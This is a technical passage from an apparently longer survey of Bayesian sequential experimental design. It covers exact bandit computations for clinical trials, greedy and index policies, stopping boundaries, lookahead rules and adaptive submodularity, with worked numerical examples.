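| 1995 | Berry and Eick (run about 1987) | 2 | 200 | Cray 2 |
| 1999 | Hardwick and Stout | 2 | over 400 | workstation |
| 1999 | Hardwick and colleagues | 3 | over 100 | one processor |
| 1999 | Hardwick and colleagues | 3 | 200 | IBM SP2, 16 processors |
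| 2019 | Jacko, whole policy | 2 | 1,440 | PC, 32 GB |
| 2019 | Jacko, Bayes risk and first choice only | 2 | 4,440 | PC, 32 GB |

Jacko's program takes a few minutes for about 1,000 patients, a few hours for 2,000 and a few days for 4,000. The values for about 3,720 patients fill 32 GB, and in longer trials the computer must keep some of them on disk, which slows it down. A trial with 4,440 patients has 16 trillion states.

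Careful programming greatly reduces running time even when the recursion is the same. Jacko collected running times from colleagues and students who had written their own programs. Three of these programs took between 191 and 331 seconds to find and store the whole policy for 240 patients, while BinaryBandit took 0.73 seconds.

### Is intractability a myth?

In a survey of the two-armed problem from the same year, Jacko calls it a "myth" that the Bayes-optimal policy is intractable. The statements quoted there include Lattimore and Szepesvári's, from their textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, that computing this policy "appears hopelessly intractable" even in relatively benign cases, and Ahuja and Birge's that "the curse of dimensionality renders exact approaches impractical." Such statements were already common decades earlier. Hardwick and colleagues quote Armitage, who wrote in 1985 that the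 computation was "prohibitive except for trivially small horizons".

Jacko also quotes a 2017 estimate, made with three others, that the world's leading supercomputer, with 1.3 petabytes of memory, could handle trials of up to 3,500 patients. A full array for a trial of that size would nearly fill this memory, since 3,501⁴ numbers of eight bytes each take up 1.2 petabytes. The values fit into 29 GB if the program overwrites those it no longer needs, stores only the possible states and uses four bytes per number.

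Jacko is clearly right about trials with two arms, independent priors and immediate yes-or-no results. A desktop computer can exactly solve many such trials with between 100 and 10,000 patients, the range the survey treats as typical in practice.

The survey's history is less convincing. Jacko lists earlier results in a table and concludes that there had apparently been no improvement since 1978, when Berry solved the problem for 100 patients. But the table omits Berry and Eick's result for 200 patients and Hardwick and Stout's for more than 400. A later version in the BinaryBandit paper adds Hardwick's result for 320 but still omits the other two. Both versions include a 2006 result for 100 to 200 patients with delayed responses, which is a harder problem. Specialists had therefore disproved the myth for trials of moderate size by the 1990s, even if many other researchers still believed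 it.

Most other bandit problems are too large to solve exactly. A computation over 16 trillion states can handle 4,440 patients with two arms, but only about 470 with three arms, 164 with four and 27 with ten. Memory would run out even sooner. For 470 patients and three arms, the program would need to hold about 200 billion values at once, compared with 15 billion for Jacko's largest problem. Lattimore and Szepesvári's statement is too strong if their benign cases include two Bernoulli arms, but with ten arms even a small trial is too large to solve exactly.

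Faster computers raise these limits only slightly. A machine ten times as fast can solve a two-arm trial with 1.8 times as many patients in the same time, or a three-arm trial with 1.5 times as many.

### Designs with restrictions

Exact computation can go further if the experimenter fixes part of the design in advance. Sokolova and colleagues, who optimise only when to stop a two-treatment trial, solve a problem with 200 stages in under a second, using about 2.7 million evaluations. This matches the number of states in a trial where every stage treats one patient with each treatment. After n stages, the two success counts are enough to describe the results, and they have (n + 1)² possible pairs of values. If the experimenter could also choose the treatment for each of the 400 patients, there would be about 1.1 billion states.

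Restrictions also made the first exact results for three arms possible. The only earlier solution that Hardwick and colleagues knew of was Palmer's 1993 knock-out tournament, in which the experimenter samples all three arms equally often until one is eliminated, then the other two equally often. Palmer's solution is optimal among tournaments of this kind, but an experimenter who can choose any arm at any time may do better.

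Other restrictions, such as requiring treatments to be randomised to guard against bias, leave the number of states unchanged. Cheng and Berry proposed a randomised design in 2007, and Williamson and colleagues developed it further. At each step the policy chooses between two lotteries, for example one that gives treatment A with probability 0.9 and one that gives treatment B with probability 0.9. A lottery's score is the weighted average of the two treatments' scores, so the recursion needs hardly any extra computation. As the probabilities approach one half, the two lotteries converge and the design approaches equal randomisation.

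### Evaluating any policy exactly

An experimenter often wants to know how a policy, optimal or not, performs at particular success rates. The evaluation recursion can calculate this, but it has to go through every state again for each new set of rates. Hardwick and colleagues use a faster method, path induction, which goes through all the states only once.

The program first works forwards from the start of the trial. For every final state, it counts the sequences of results that would lead the policy there. All these sequences have the same probability, because each contains the same successes and failures on each arm. With two arms and success rates p₁ and p₂, the probability of the final state is

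(number of sequences) × p₁^s₁ (1 − p₁)^f₁ p₂^s₂ (1 − p₂)^f₂.

Robbins's rule stays with a treatment after a success and switches after a failure. If the first patient receives treatment 1, the first two patients can produce one success and one failure on treatment 1 only if the success comes first, because a first failure would send the second patient to treatment 2. The count of sequences is therefore 1, and the probability of this result is p₁(1 − p₁). If a policy makes some choices at random, the program adds up the probabilities of those choices instead of counting whole sequences.

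Once the program has the counts, it can evaluate the policy at new success rates by summing over only the final states. For three arms and 100 patients, 97 million of the 1.7 billion states are final. This considerably reduces the computation needed to check a design under nearly a hundred different conditions, which Hardwick and colleagues say is often useful.

They used path induction to compare equal allocation, the greedy policy and the policy that minimises expected failures in a trial of three treatments, with a uniform prior on each treatment's success rate. For each design, they looked for the lowest probability of selecting, at the end of the trial, a treatment whose success rate is within 0.1 of the best. The policy that minimises expected failures came very close to equal allocation on this measure and had far fewer failures. The greedy policy also had few failures but was much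 worse at finding the best treatment. If the true rates are 1, 0.9 and 0.9, it has more than a 60% chance of never trying the best treatment. When the first treatment tried succeeds, its estimated rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3 while the estimates for the untested treatments stay at 1/2, so the greedy policy keeps choosing it.

Hardwick and colleagues found the lowest probabilities in this comparison by searching only cases in which two treatments are equally good and the third is better by exactly 0.1. Stout and Hardwick say it seems reasonable to assume that the lowest probability occurs in such a case for these designs, though for some contrived designs it occurs elsewhere.

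Jacko recommends exact evaluation over simulation because it has no sampling error, but simulation is often accurate enough and takes much less computation. Suppose 1,200 patients are divided equally at random between treatments with success rates of 0.7 and 0.9. The number of successes has a standard deviation of about 14, so 77,000 simulated trials are enough to estimate its mean with a standard error of 0.05. Those trials involve 92 million simulated patients, whereas the evaluation recursion would visit 87 billion states. However, simulation can't show how far a policy falls short of the optimum unless someone has already computed the optimum.

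### What the optimal policy gains

In the four-patient trial that Stout and Hardwick use as an example, the optimal policy raises the average number of successes from 2 to 2.27, but very little of this gain comes from planning ahead. The greedy policy makes the same choices as the optimal one except possibly after a success and then a failure on the first treatment, when both treatments have an estimated success rate of 1/2. The optimal policy then tries the untested treatment, because a success would raise its estimate to 2/3, compared with 3/5 for the first treatment. Choosing the first treatment instead reduces the expected number of successes by 1/30, and this situation arises in only one trial in six.

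With 100 patients, doctors who knew from the start which treatment was better would average 66.7 successes. The optimal policy averages 64.9, achieving nearly nine tenths of the possible improvement over a fixed allocation. The shortfall is proportionally much smaller in much longer trials. Jacko finds that with 3,000 patients, the optimal policy averages about 5 fewer successes than the 2,000 that doctors would average if they knew the better treatment.

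These figures assume that the doctors see each result before treating the next patient. Stout and Hardwick also solved the problem with delayed results for 100 patients. They assumed that patients arrive at random at a steady average rate and that the time until each result is exponentially distributed, so six counts are enough to describe the state. They compared the optimal policy with a popular rule, randomised play-the-winner. Under this rule, doctors use an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each patient, they draw a ball, give the treatment it represents and return the ball. When the result arrives, they add a ball for the same treatment after a success, or for the other treatment after a failure.

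| Average delay, in average gaps between patients | Optimal policy | Randomised play-the-winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64.9 | 57.9 |
| 1 | 64.8 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 57.3 |
| 100 | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| 1,000 | 55.8 | 52.6 |

The table shows the average number of successes. When the average delay is 100 gaps, only about 37% of the results have arrived by the time the doctors treat the last patient. Even so, the optimal policy averages more successes than randomised play-the-winner does with almost no delay. These results weaken a common objection to adaptive trials, that responses arrive too slowly to be useful, though real delays may not follow an exponential distribution.

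Jacko's survey covers longer trials with immediate results and evaluates each design exactly at four pairs of true success rates. The next table shows how many fewer successes each design produces on average in a trial of 1,200 patients than giving everyone the better treatment. The upper confidence bound rule adds a bonus to each treatment's observed success rate, with a larger bonus for treatments given to fewer patients, and chooses the treatment with the highest total. The knowledge gradient chooses as if the doctors would learn from only one more patient and then give all the remaining patients the treatment that looked better.

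| True success rates | Equal allocation | Greedy | Upper confidence bound | Knowledge gradient | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 120 | 74.3 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 120 | 54.4 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 120 | 36.2 | 18.2 | 11.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 120 | 7.0 | 18.4 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The optimal policy is far ahead in the first three rows of the table, but some simple rules not listed there come much closer to it. In one of Jacko's designs, the doctors give each of the first 69 or so patients the treatment with fewer failures so far, and then follow the greedy policy. This design loses between 3.7 and 7.3 successes at the four pairs of rates, only 1 to 2.5 more than the optimal policy. It takes almost no computation, but nobody would know how little it could be improved without the exact solution.

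### Why another policy can win at particular success rates

In the last row of the table, the knowledge gradient loses fewer successes than the optimal policy. The optimal policy minimizes the average loss over the prior, so another policy can have a lower loss at some pairs of success rates, though not at all of them. For example, a doctor who always gives treatment 1 loses nothing when treatment 1 is better.

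At success rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the knowledge gradient gains 1.3 more successes than the optimal policy, but at 0.7 and 0.9 it loses 35 more. The uniform priors in these calculations make low success rates no more likely than high ones, so the small advantage can't make up for the large loss.

The greedy policy also does unusually well when success rates are low. In trials with 60 patients and success rates of 0.1 and 0.3, it loses 1.84 successes, while the optimal policy loses 2.02. Its estimates start at 1/2, so the estimate for a treatment that usually fails soon drops below that of a treatment with few or no results, and the policy switches. It therefore tests both treatments without planning ahead. When both success rates are high, the estimate for the first treatment soon rises above 1/2, and the greedy policy may never test the other treatment properly.

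An experimenter who expects both success rates to be low should put this expectation into the prior and rerun the recursion. The resulting policy has the lowest possible average loss under the new prior, although other policies may do better at particular success rates.

A longer trial can even reduce the optimal policy's loss at a given pair of success rates. At 0.7 and 0.9, the policy loses 2.64 successes in a trial of 660 patients but only 2.54 in a trial of 1,200. More future patients stand to benefit from early tests in the longer trial, so the doctors would follow a different policy from the start, with more testing. The extra testing makes them less likely to settle on the worse treatment, and at these rates this apparently prevents slightly more lost successes than the tests cause.

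## Problems whose structure makes the recursion easy

Jacko's program visits trillions of states because the optimal choice might differ between them. In a few kinds of problem, the optimal choices follow a simple pattern, so the experimenter needs only a formula, a fixed list of designs or a small table. Each pattern depends on a particular property of the model or the loss, and usually fails without it.

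### When the outcomes do not matter

In linear regression with normal noise of known variance σ² and a normal prior, the posterior covariance matrix Σₙ after n observations satisfies

Σₙ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ + (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/σ²,

where xxᵀ is the table of products of all pairs of entries of x. The outcomes do not appear in this formula. Suppose the terminal risk depends only on Σ_N, as it does for squared error, where it is a sum of posterior variances. One step before the end, the experimenter averages R_N over the last outcome, but R_N is the same for every outcome, so the average changes nothing. The minimum over x_N then depends only on the earlier designs. The same happens at every earlier step, so all the averages disappear:

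R₀ = min over x₁, …, x_N of R_N.

This is the batch problem, so the experimenter loses nothing by fixing every design at the start.

Huan and Marzouk use a problem of this kind to test an approximate method. Each of two experiments gives z = θx plus noise of variance 1, where θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 9, and x must lie between 0.1 and 3. The final variance v satisfies 1/v = 1/9 + x₁² + x₂². The reward is the information gained about θ, minus a penalty for missing a target variance of 2. Without the penalty, the best choice would always be x = 3, which even a poor method might find. The expected reward is

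½ ln(9/v) − 2(ln v − ln 2)².

It reaches its maximum, about 0.7833, when ln v = ln 2 − 1/8, or v ≈ 1.76. Any permitted pair of designs with x₁² + x₂² ≈ 0.455 achieves this, such as x₁ = x₂ = 0.477.

Over 1,000 simulated pairs of experiments, Huan and Marzouk's method averages 0.78 if it stores the posterior as a mean and a variance, and 0.75 if it stores it on a grid, each with a standard error of 0.02. Designs drawn at random average −8.5. The method finds good designs, but this example can't show whether it uses feedback well, because feedback has no value here. The greedy policy is slightly suboptimal because it reaches the ideal variance with the first experiment and overshoots with the second, which lowers its value by about 0.0006.

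Even when a batch design is optimal, the best batch may be hard to find. Suppose a laboratory wants to learn the weights of 3N objects, which have independent normal priors with equal variances. Its scale gives the total weight of three objects plus noise, and only certain triples fit on it. The laboratory can make N weighings and wants to gain as much information as possible. The gain is the joint entropy of the N readings minus the entropy of the noise, so it is largest when the readings are independent. This requires that no two weighings share an object, so the N triples must include every object exactly once. Deciding whether a list of triples contains such a selection is exact cover by 3-sets, a standard NP-complete problem.

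Choosing the batch one weighing at a time doesn't always work. With six objects and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5}, all three are equally good first choices, but a laboratory that starts with {3, 4, 5} can't avoid an overlap. Huan and Marzouk point out that this shortcut differs from a greedy policy, which uses each outcome to choose the next design.

A Gaussian process with a known covariance function has the same property as linear regression, since its posterior covariance doesn't depend on the outcomes. If the engineer in the simulator problem wanted to estimate the average stress over all operating conditions, a batch of 50 points would be optimal. A batch generally isn't optimal for estimating the failure probability, because the most useful runs are near the boundary where f(x) crosses the threshold u, and the engineer needs outcomes to find that boundary. Outcomes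 also matter if the engineer has to learn the noise variance or the covariance function from the data. Robbins's problem with unknown standard deviations is a simple example.

### When the greedy policy is optimal

Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty Questions with Noise*, study a game in which a player searches for a target. The player has a prior density for the target's position and may ask N questions of the form "Is the target in the set A?", choosing any set A each time. The replies are noisy, with density f₁ if the true answer is yes and f₀ if it is no. The loss is the entropy H of the final posterior, in bits.

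If A contains the target with posterior probability u, the question lowers the expected entropy by

φ(u) = H(u f₁ + (1 − u) f₀) − u H(f₁) − (1 − u) H(f₀).

The first term is the entropy of the reply, and the other two subtract the part due to noise. Let C be the largest value of φ, and u* a probability at which φ reaches it. Since the target's position is continuous, the player can always find a set with probability u*. The best next question therefore lowers the expected entropy by C, whatever the posterior pₙ is.

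Backward induction then gives a formula for the value function:

Rₙ = H(pₙ) − (N − n)C.

This is true at n = N, where no questions remain. If it is true at n + 1, then

Rₙ = min over A of Eₙ[ H(pₙ₊₁) ] − (N − n − 1)C = H(pₙ) − C − (N − n − 1)C,

which is the formula for n. The term (N − n − 1)C doesn't depend on A, so the player should simply minimise the expected entropy after the next reply, as the greedy policy does. No question can improve the player's prospects for later questions, because the best later questions always gain C each.

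If each reply is wrong with probability ε, then u* is 1/2 and C = 1 − h(ε), where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. When 20% of replies are wrong, C is about 0.28 bits, so the player needs 72 questions to reduce the expected entropy as much as 20 questions would with perfect replies.

Jedynak and colleagues describe two optimal policies for finding a target on a line. With symmetric errors, each question in the first policy is whether the target lies to the left of the posterior median. The second, called the dyadic policy, divides the line into intervals. Each question is whether the target lies in the left part of any interval, and all the parts are then divided again for the next question. For a target between 0 and 1 with a uniform prior and symmetric errors, this is the same as asking for each binary digit of the target's position in turn. The dyadic policy's questions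 don't depend on the replies, so a batch design is optimal here too. The two policies have the same expected entropy, but the results of the median policy vary widely from one run to the next. With symmetric yes-or-no errors, the dyadic policy always ends with the same entropy.

They use the dyadic policy to find a letter T in noisy images of 65,536 pixels. Sixteen questions about the binary digits of its row and column should reduce the expected entropy from 16 bits to 12.32, and the average in their tests was 12.3. The program then checks individual pixels in order of probability. It needs 2,022 checks on average, about a fifteenth as many as an exhaustive search. But the theorem doesn't show that the policy minimises the number of checks, which is a different loss from entropy.

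The argument also needs a continuous target. Suppose there are four possible items, one with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/6 each, and the player may ask two questions, which are answered without error. The greedy player first asks about the likely item, because this splits the probability evenly. After a yes, the second question adds no information, and after a no, one question isn't enough to separate the remaining three items. The expected remaining entropy is 1/3 of a bit. A player who first asks about any pair of items can always identify the right one with the second question. The greedy policy fails because the best second question no longer has the same value after every reply.

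The noise must also depend only on the true answer. This condition fails in many searches for the point where a function crosses zero, because measurements of the function's sign are less reliable near the crossing. When the target is a point in the plane, the joint entropy can be very low even if the player knows almost nothing about one coordinate, so Jedynak and colleagues also consider the larger of the two coordinates' entropies. They write that finding the exact optimum for this loss "seems out of reach", but they give a policy that reduces it at the best possible long-run rate. If C₁ and C₂ are the most information that a question about the first and second coordinate can provide, the policy asks about the first with probability C₂/(C₁ + C₂), so the coordinate that is harder to learn gets more questions.

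A greedy policy is also optimal for finding which of two populations has the larger mean, if the means have independent normal priors and observations have normal noise with the same known variance. The policy always samples the population whose mean is more uncertain, and it is optimal for any budget. This is the two-population case of the selection problem that Frazier, Powell and Dayanik studied in *A Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Sequential Information Collection* (2008).

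To see why, let D be the difference between the two posterior means. The expected true mean of the selected population is half the sum of the posterior means plus half of |D|. The expected sum is the same under every policy, so the experimenter should maximise the expected value of |D|. Each observation changes D by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance equal to the resulting reduction in the posterior variance. D therefore behaves like a random walk that runs longer the more the variance falls. A longer walk can only increase the expected value of |D|, so the best policy is the one that reduces the total variance most. Each further observation of a population reduces its variance by less than the one before, so taking the largest reduction at every step gives the largest total.

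For example, if the prior variances are 4 and 1 and the noise variance is 4, the first three observations should come from the first population. Both variances are then 1, and the experimenter should alternate. The schedule doesn't depend on the outcomes, and it is also the best one for estimating the difference between the means.

With three populations, an experimenter should stop sampling one that has fallen far behind, and can identify it only from the outcomes. With Bernoulli arms, the posterior variances depend on the outcomes. The greedy policy then has at most an approximate guarantee.

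### Independent arms and the Gittins index

A bandit problem with many arms becomes much easier if it never ends and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some discount factor γ below 1. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) explain how to solve this problem one arm at a time when the arms are independent and only the arm the player uses changes state.

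Suppose the player has only one arm and can stop at any time to collect a fixed sum α. The player should stop immediately if α is large enough, and use the arm at least once if α is small enough. The arm's Gittins index is the value of α at which these two choices are equally good. Using the arm with the highest index at every step is optimal for the original problem.

As an example, take a coin that is equally likely to be perfect or useless, with a dollar for every head and γ = 0.9. A perfect coin is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 dollars. After a tail, the player stops and collects α one step later, so the index satisfies

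α = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9α.

This gives α ≈ 9.09, the same value as an arm that always pays 91 cents per toss. The coin's expected payment on the first toss is 50 cents. The rest of its index comes from the chance to keep using the coin if it turns out to be perfect.

For ten Bernoulli arms with the same prior, a single table gives the index for each pair of success and failure counts. It needs 5,151 entries to cover the first 100 observations, compared with about 3 × 10²² joint states. Calculating them still requires dynamic programming, which has to stop at some distant horizon because the problem has no last step.

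With a fixed budget and no discounting, the index depends on how many tosses remain. Suppose the player has n tosses left and the alternative to the coin pays a guaranteed λ per toss. The two options are equally good when nλ = ½n + ½(n − 1)λ, or λ = n/(n + 1). The coin is worth 91 cents per toss with ten tosses left, 67 cents with two and 50 cents with one. Tossing any arm therefore changes the indices of all the others, but the theorem requires unused arms to stay the same.

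Following an index can be suboptimal when the number of plays is limited. For example, arm A pays 3 dollars on its first play and nothing afterwards, while arm B pays 5 dollars only on its second play. With unlimited plays and little discounting, the player should use A first because this only slightly delays the money from B. With two plays left, using A first means losing the 5 dollars. The finite-horizon index, which is the highest average reward per play that an arm can provide before the horizon, is 3 for A and 2.5 for B, so a player who follows it earns 3 dollars instead of 5.

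*Computing a Classic Index for Finite-Horizon Bandits* gives an efficient exact algorithm for this version. The index solves the problem when there is one uncertain arm and a known alternative, but it is only a heuristic when there are several uncertain arms. Jacko describes two separate schools of research, one associated with Gittins that studies discounted infinite horizons and one associated with Donald Berry that studies finite horizons. A clinical trial with a fixed number of patients has a finite horizon.

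An index can also solve some problems where only the final choice earns a reward. In Pandora's box, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, each closed box contains an unknown prize v and costs c to open. The player may open as many boxes as they like, then takes one prize from an open box. A box's Gittins index G is the solution of

E[ max(v − G, 0) ] = c.

A box's index is the value G at which opening the box is just worth its cost to a player who already has a prize worth G. The optimal policy is to open boxes in order of decreasing index and stop once the best prize found exceeds the index of every closed box.

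In Scully and Terenin's example, the player already has a prize of 10. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty and costs 1 to open. A player who looks only one step ahead opens box 1, which has an expected gain of 1, compared with 0.6 for box 2. But the optimal policy opens box 2 first because its index is 13, compared with 12 for box 1. This policy earns 11.4 on average, while starting with box 1 earns 11.3. In other examples, this gap can be arbitrarily large.

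To see why the index works, suppose an investor pays to open each box and, if the player takes its prize, keeps any part above G. By the definition of G, the investor breaks even on average if the player takes every prize that exceeds its box's index, and otherwise loses money. The player pays nothing and receives the prize capped at G, so no policy can give the player more than the expected value of the highest capped prize. The player and investor together receive what the player would have received alone, and the investor never profits on average, so this is also an upper limit for the original problem. The index policy reaches this limit because it takes every prize above its cap and always ends with the highest capped prize. In the example, the highest capped prize is 13 with probability 1/5, 12 with probability 2/5 and 10 with probability 2/5, which gives an expected value of 11.4.

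This argument fails under a fixed budget because the player may run out of openings before reaching the box with the highest capped prize. If the player may open only one more box, box 1 is better, with an expected value of 11 against 10.6 for box 2, even though box 2 has the higher index. The earlier three-coin example showed that no index can solve the coin problem with equal costs.

The player in Pandora's box also can't take a prize without opening its box, whereas doctors can recommend a treatment without testing it further. Scully and Terenin treat the version that allows this as a harder problem, in which the index policy is generally not optimal. The same is true when the prizes are correlated, as in a Gaussian process. They call the optimality theorem "rather fragile", but argue that the index is often a good heuristic even where the theorem doesn't apply.

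### Stopping boundaries

The one-arm problem that defines the index is a stopping problem, where the experimenter chooses only whether to continue. If the information state is a single number, the optimal policy often consists of one or two boundaries for that number at each step.

Suppose a laboratory must declare a shipment contaminated or clean, and a wrong verdict has a loss of 1. Each test adds 0.05 to the loss and is correct 80% of the time. The state is p, the probability of contamination. Any fixed plan for testing and reaching a verdict has one expected loss if the shipment is contaminated and another if it is clean, so its overall risk is a straight line in p. Rₙ(p) is the minimum of many such lines, so it is concave, meaning its graph never falls below the line segment between any two of its points.

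Declaring contamination immediately has a risk of 1 − p. If this is the best choice at some probability p₀, then Rₙ equals 1 − p at p₀ and at p = 1, where both are zero. By concavity, Rₙ can't be less than 1 − p between these points, so declaring contamination is optimal for every p above p₀. The same argument applies to declaring the shipment clean when p is low. The laboratory therefore needs only two thresholds for each number of tests left.

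| Tests left | Declare clean below | Declare contaminated above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.846 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 0.848 |
| 4 | 0.138 | 0.862 |
| 5 | 0.137 | 0.863 |

If the probability of contamination starts at 0.5, one positive result raises it to 0.8. The laboratory should then declare the shipment contaminated if only one test remains, but test again if two or more remain. With unlimited tests, the stopping boundaries are the same at every step, and the optimal policy is Wald's sequential probability ratio test.

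A similar approach works for an unknown normal mean with known noise variance, because the experimenter needs boundaries only for the posterior mean at each step. Huan and Marzouk note that most earlier attempts to apply dynamic programming to experimental design dealt with stopping problems, motivated by clinical trials. Some used losses and priors that lead to thresholds on the posterior mean.

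In simulations by Sokolova and colleagues, the optimal stopping rule needs 14 to 26 patients per treatment on average, compared with 42 to 100 for other designs. But it is much less likely to detect a real difference between the treatments, because the loss it minimises puts too little weight on missed differences to justify a longer trial. A version that includes the standard for declaring success in the final reward detects more real differences and still needs fewer patients.

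With three hypotheses, the state consists of two probabilities, and the boundaries are curves instead of single numbers. Concavity shows only that the states in which a given verdict is optimal form a convex region, so the laboratory still has to find the curves around these regions at every step. With ten hypotheses, the state has nine coordinates and the boundaries are eight-dimensional surfaces, so even a pure stopping problem is subject to the curse of dimensionality.

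## Looking only a few steps ahead

Most experiments have none of these structures. The experimenter can still plan a few steps ahead, make the first observation in the plan, and plan again after seeing the outcome. Bect and colleagues derive this method directly from the recursion. They cut the nested minima and averages after k steps and replace Rₙ₊ₖ, the exact value of the rest of the problem, with a surrogate R̃ₙ₊ₖ that is easier to compute. The score of a design x is then

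Jₙ(x) = Eₙ[ min over xₙ₊₂ of Eₙ₊₁[ … min over xₙ₊ₖ of Eₙ₊ₖ₋₁[ R̃ₙ₊ₖ ] … ] | xₙ₊₁ = x ],

and the k-step lookahead rule picks the design with the lowest score.

A simple surrogate is the risk of stopping after those k observations and making the final decision. With this surrogate, k = 1 gives the greedy policy and k = N − n gives the exact solution. The rule therefore chooses the last k designs optimally given the history before them, so only earlier designs can be suboptimal.

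If the chemist looks three steps ahead before each of 20 runs, the computer examines about 144 million cases in total, compared with 10⁴⁶ in the full tree.

### One-step rules

With k = 1, the experimenter chooses a measure of the remaining uncertainty and picks the design that minimises its expected value after the next outcome. Bect and colleagues call this stepwise uncertainty reduction. In the simulator problem, the obvious measure is the posterior variance of the failure probability α. Another is the average of p(1 − p) over the operating conditions, where p is the posterior probability that the part breaks under a given condition. This average is never smaller than the variance of α and is easier to compute because it doesn't require joint probabilities for pairs of conditions.

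Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger (2016), in *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments*, treat two popular rules from Bayesian optimisation as cases of the same method. Bayesian optimisation is the search for the maximum of an expensive function, usually with a Gaussian process as the prior. If M is the highest value found so far, the *expected improvement* at x is the average of max(f(x) − M, 0). When f(x) has posterior mean m and standard deviation s, this equals

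(m − M)Φ(z) + sφ(z),  with z = (m − M)/s,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. If M = 10, a point with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 has an expected improvement of 0.40, while a point with mean 9 and standard deviation 3 has 0.76. The rule therefore picks the second point, although its expected value is lower.

The *knowledge gradient*, one of the trial designs that Jacko compared, here scores each point by how much observing it is expected to raise the highest posterior mean at any point, observed or not. This takes more computation because each possible outcome requires a new search for the highest mean.

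Looking two steps ahead is much harder, even with expected improvement. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, point out that the two-step score has no formula, because it requires a global search for each possible first outcome and then an average of the results. With 50 sampled outcomes and 50 trial points per search, scoring one candidate takes 2,500 evaluations of the one-step formula. Bect and colleagues use only one-step rules for the simulator problem and leave open whether looking further ahead would be significantly better.

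### Two coins and an unreliable test

Two fair coins are flipped and hidden, and Y is 1 if they show different faces and 0 if they match. A player may make two observations and must then guess Y, losing 1 if the guess is wrong. For each observation, the player can inspect one coin or use a test that reports Y correctly with probability 0.8.

Inspecting one coin leaves the risk at 0.5, because the other coin is still equally likely to match it or not. The third test lowers the risk to 0.2, so the greedy player starts there. No second test then lowers the risk further. Inspecting one coin still gives no information about Y, and repeating the third test leaves the average risk at 0.2, even if its errors are independent. Two reports that agree are more reliable than one, but when the reports conflict, the player can only guess. Inspecting both coins instead reveals Y and lowers the risk to 0.

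In the four-box problem, the greedy rule scored all three first questions equally, so a lucky choice could still lead to the optimal policy. Here it gives the wrong observation a strictly higher score.

Looking two steps ahead solves this example, but not a slightly larger one. Suppose Y is 1 if an odd number of three coins show heads, and the player can make three observations. The lowest risk the player can reach in two steps is 0.2, whether they start with the test or a coin. A two-step rule therefore gives no reason to start with a coin, even though inspecting all three coins would reduce the risk to zero.

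### When greedy choices are nearly optimal

The greedy player loses because inspecting the second coin becomes more valuable after inspecting the first. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, prove that the loss is limited if this never happens. They consider a finite list of observations, each of which reveals a fixed hidden state. Let Δ(x | h) be the expected increase in utility from observation x after history h. The utility is *adaptive submodular* if

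Δ(x | h) ≥ Δ(x | h′)

whenever h′ contains everything in h and possibly more, and x is not yet in h′. In other words, waiting never makes an observation more useful on average. If Δ is also never negative, the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected utility of the best policy with the same budget.

The proof compares the greedy policy's next step with everything the optimal policy could add. Suppose the greedy policy has reached history h, where the most useful single observation is worth Δ*. Running the whole optimal policy from there would add at most NΔ* on average, because observations don't become more useful later and so each of its N observations would add at most Δ* on average. The greedy policy's next observation adds Δ*, so on average it closes at least 1/N of the gap to the optimum. After N observations, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/N)ᴺ of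 the original one, which is less than 1/e. With twice as many observations as the optimal policy, the greedy policy is guaranteed 86% of the optimal policy's utility.

In the coin example, let the utility be the reduction in risk from 0.5. Inspecting the second coin is worth nothing at first but 0.5 once the player has inspected the first coin, which violates the condition. The greedy player gains 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, or 60%, which is below the guarantee. If the third test were correct only 60% of the time, the player would still choose it first and would gain only 20% of what is possible. This fraction approaches zero as the third test's accuracy approaches 50%.

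Golovin and Krause give, as one example of an adaptive submodular problem, placing sensors one at a time to cover an area when each may turn out to be faulty. A new sensor covers less new ground if others are already working nearby. Adaptive submodularity tends to fail when one observation helps to interpret or choose another, as the register did in the two-vial example. The active search pools with secret sets are an extreme case.

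This guarantee, like Guha's guarantees for choosing the best arm, does little to limit the remaining risk. If the optimal policy reduces the risk from 0.5 to 0.01, a greedy policy that achieves 63% of that reduction leaves a risk of 0.19, nineteen times as high.

Adaptive submodularity also saves computation. An old score is an upper limit on the new one, so the experimenter doesn't have to recalculate every score after each outcome. In two sensor problems, Golovin and Krause found that skipping unnecessary recalculations made the greedy policy about 4 to 40 times faster. The guarantee also weakens only gradually if the prior is slightly wrong. If the assumed probability of every possible set of hidden states is within 10% of the true one, the guaranteed fraction falls from 63% to 56%.

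### Consistency with an unlimited budget

A greedy policy might also never find the answer, however many observations it makes. But Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger prove that, for several one-step rules, the remaining uncertainty Hₙ goes to zero with probability 1. They assume that the unknown function is continuous and drawn from the Gaussian process used as the prior, and that the set of designs is compact, such as a closed box.

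Their argument starts from the fact that an observation never increases the expected uncertainty, whatever the design. The expected reductions over the whole experiment add up to at most the initial uncertainty H₀, so they must shrink to zero. The greedy policy always takes the largest expected reduction available, so the largest available reduction must also shrink to zero. The argument also requires some continuity conditions, and that whenever uncertainty remains, some single observation is expected to reduce it. Under these conditions, the uncertainty itself must go to zero.

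The coin example fails this requirement. After one report from the third test, the expected risk is still 0.2, but no single observation lowers it.

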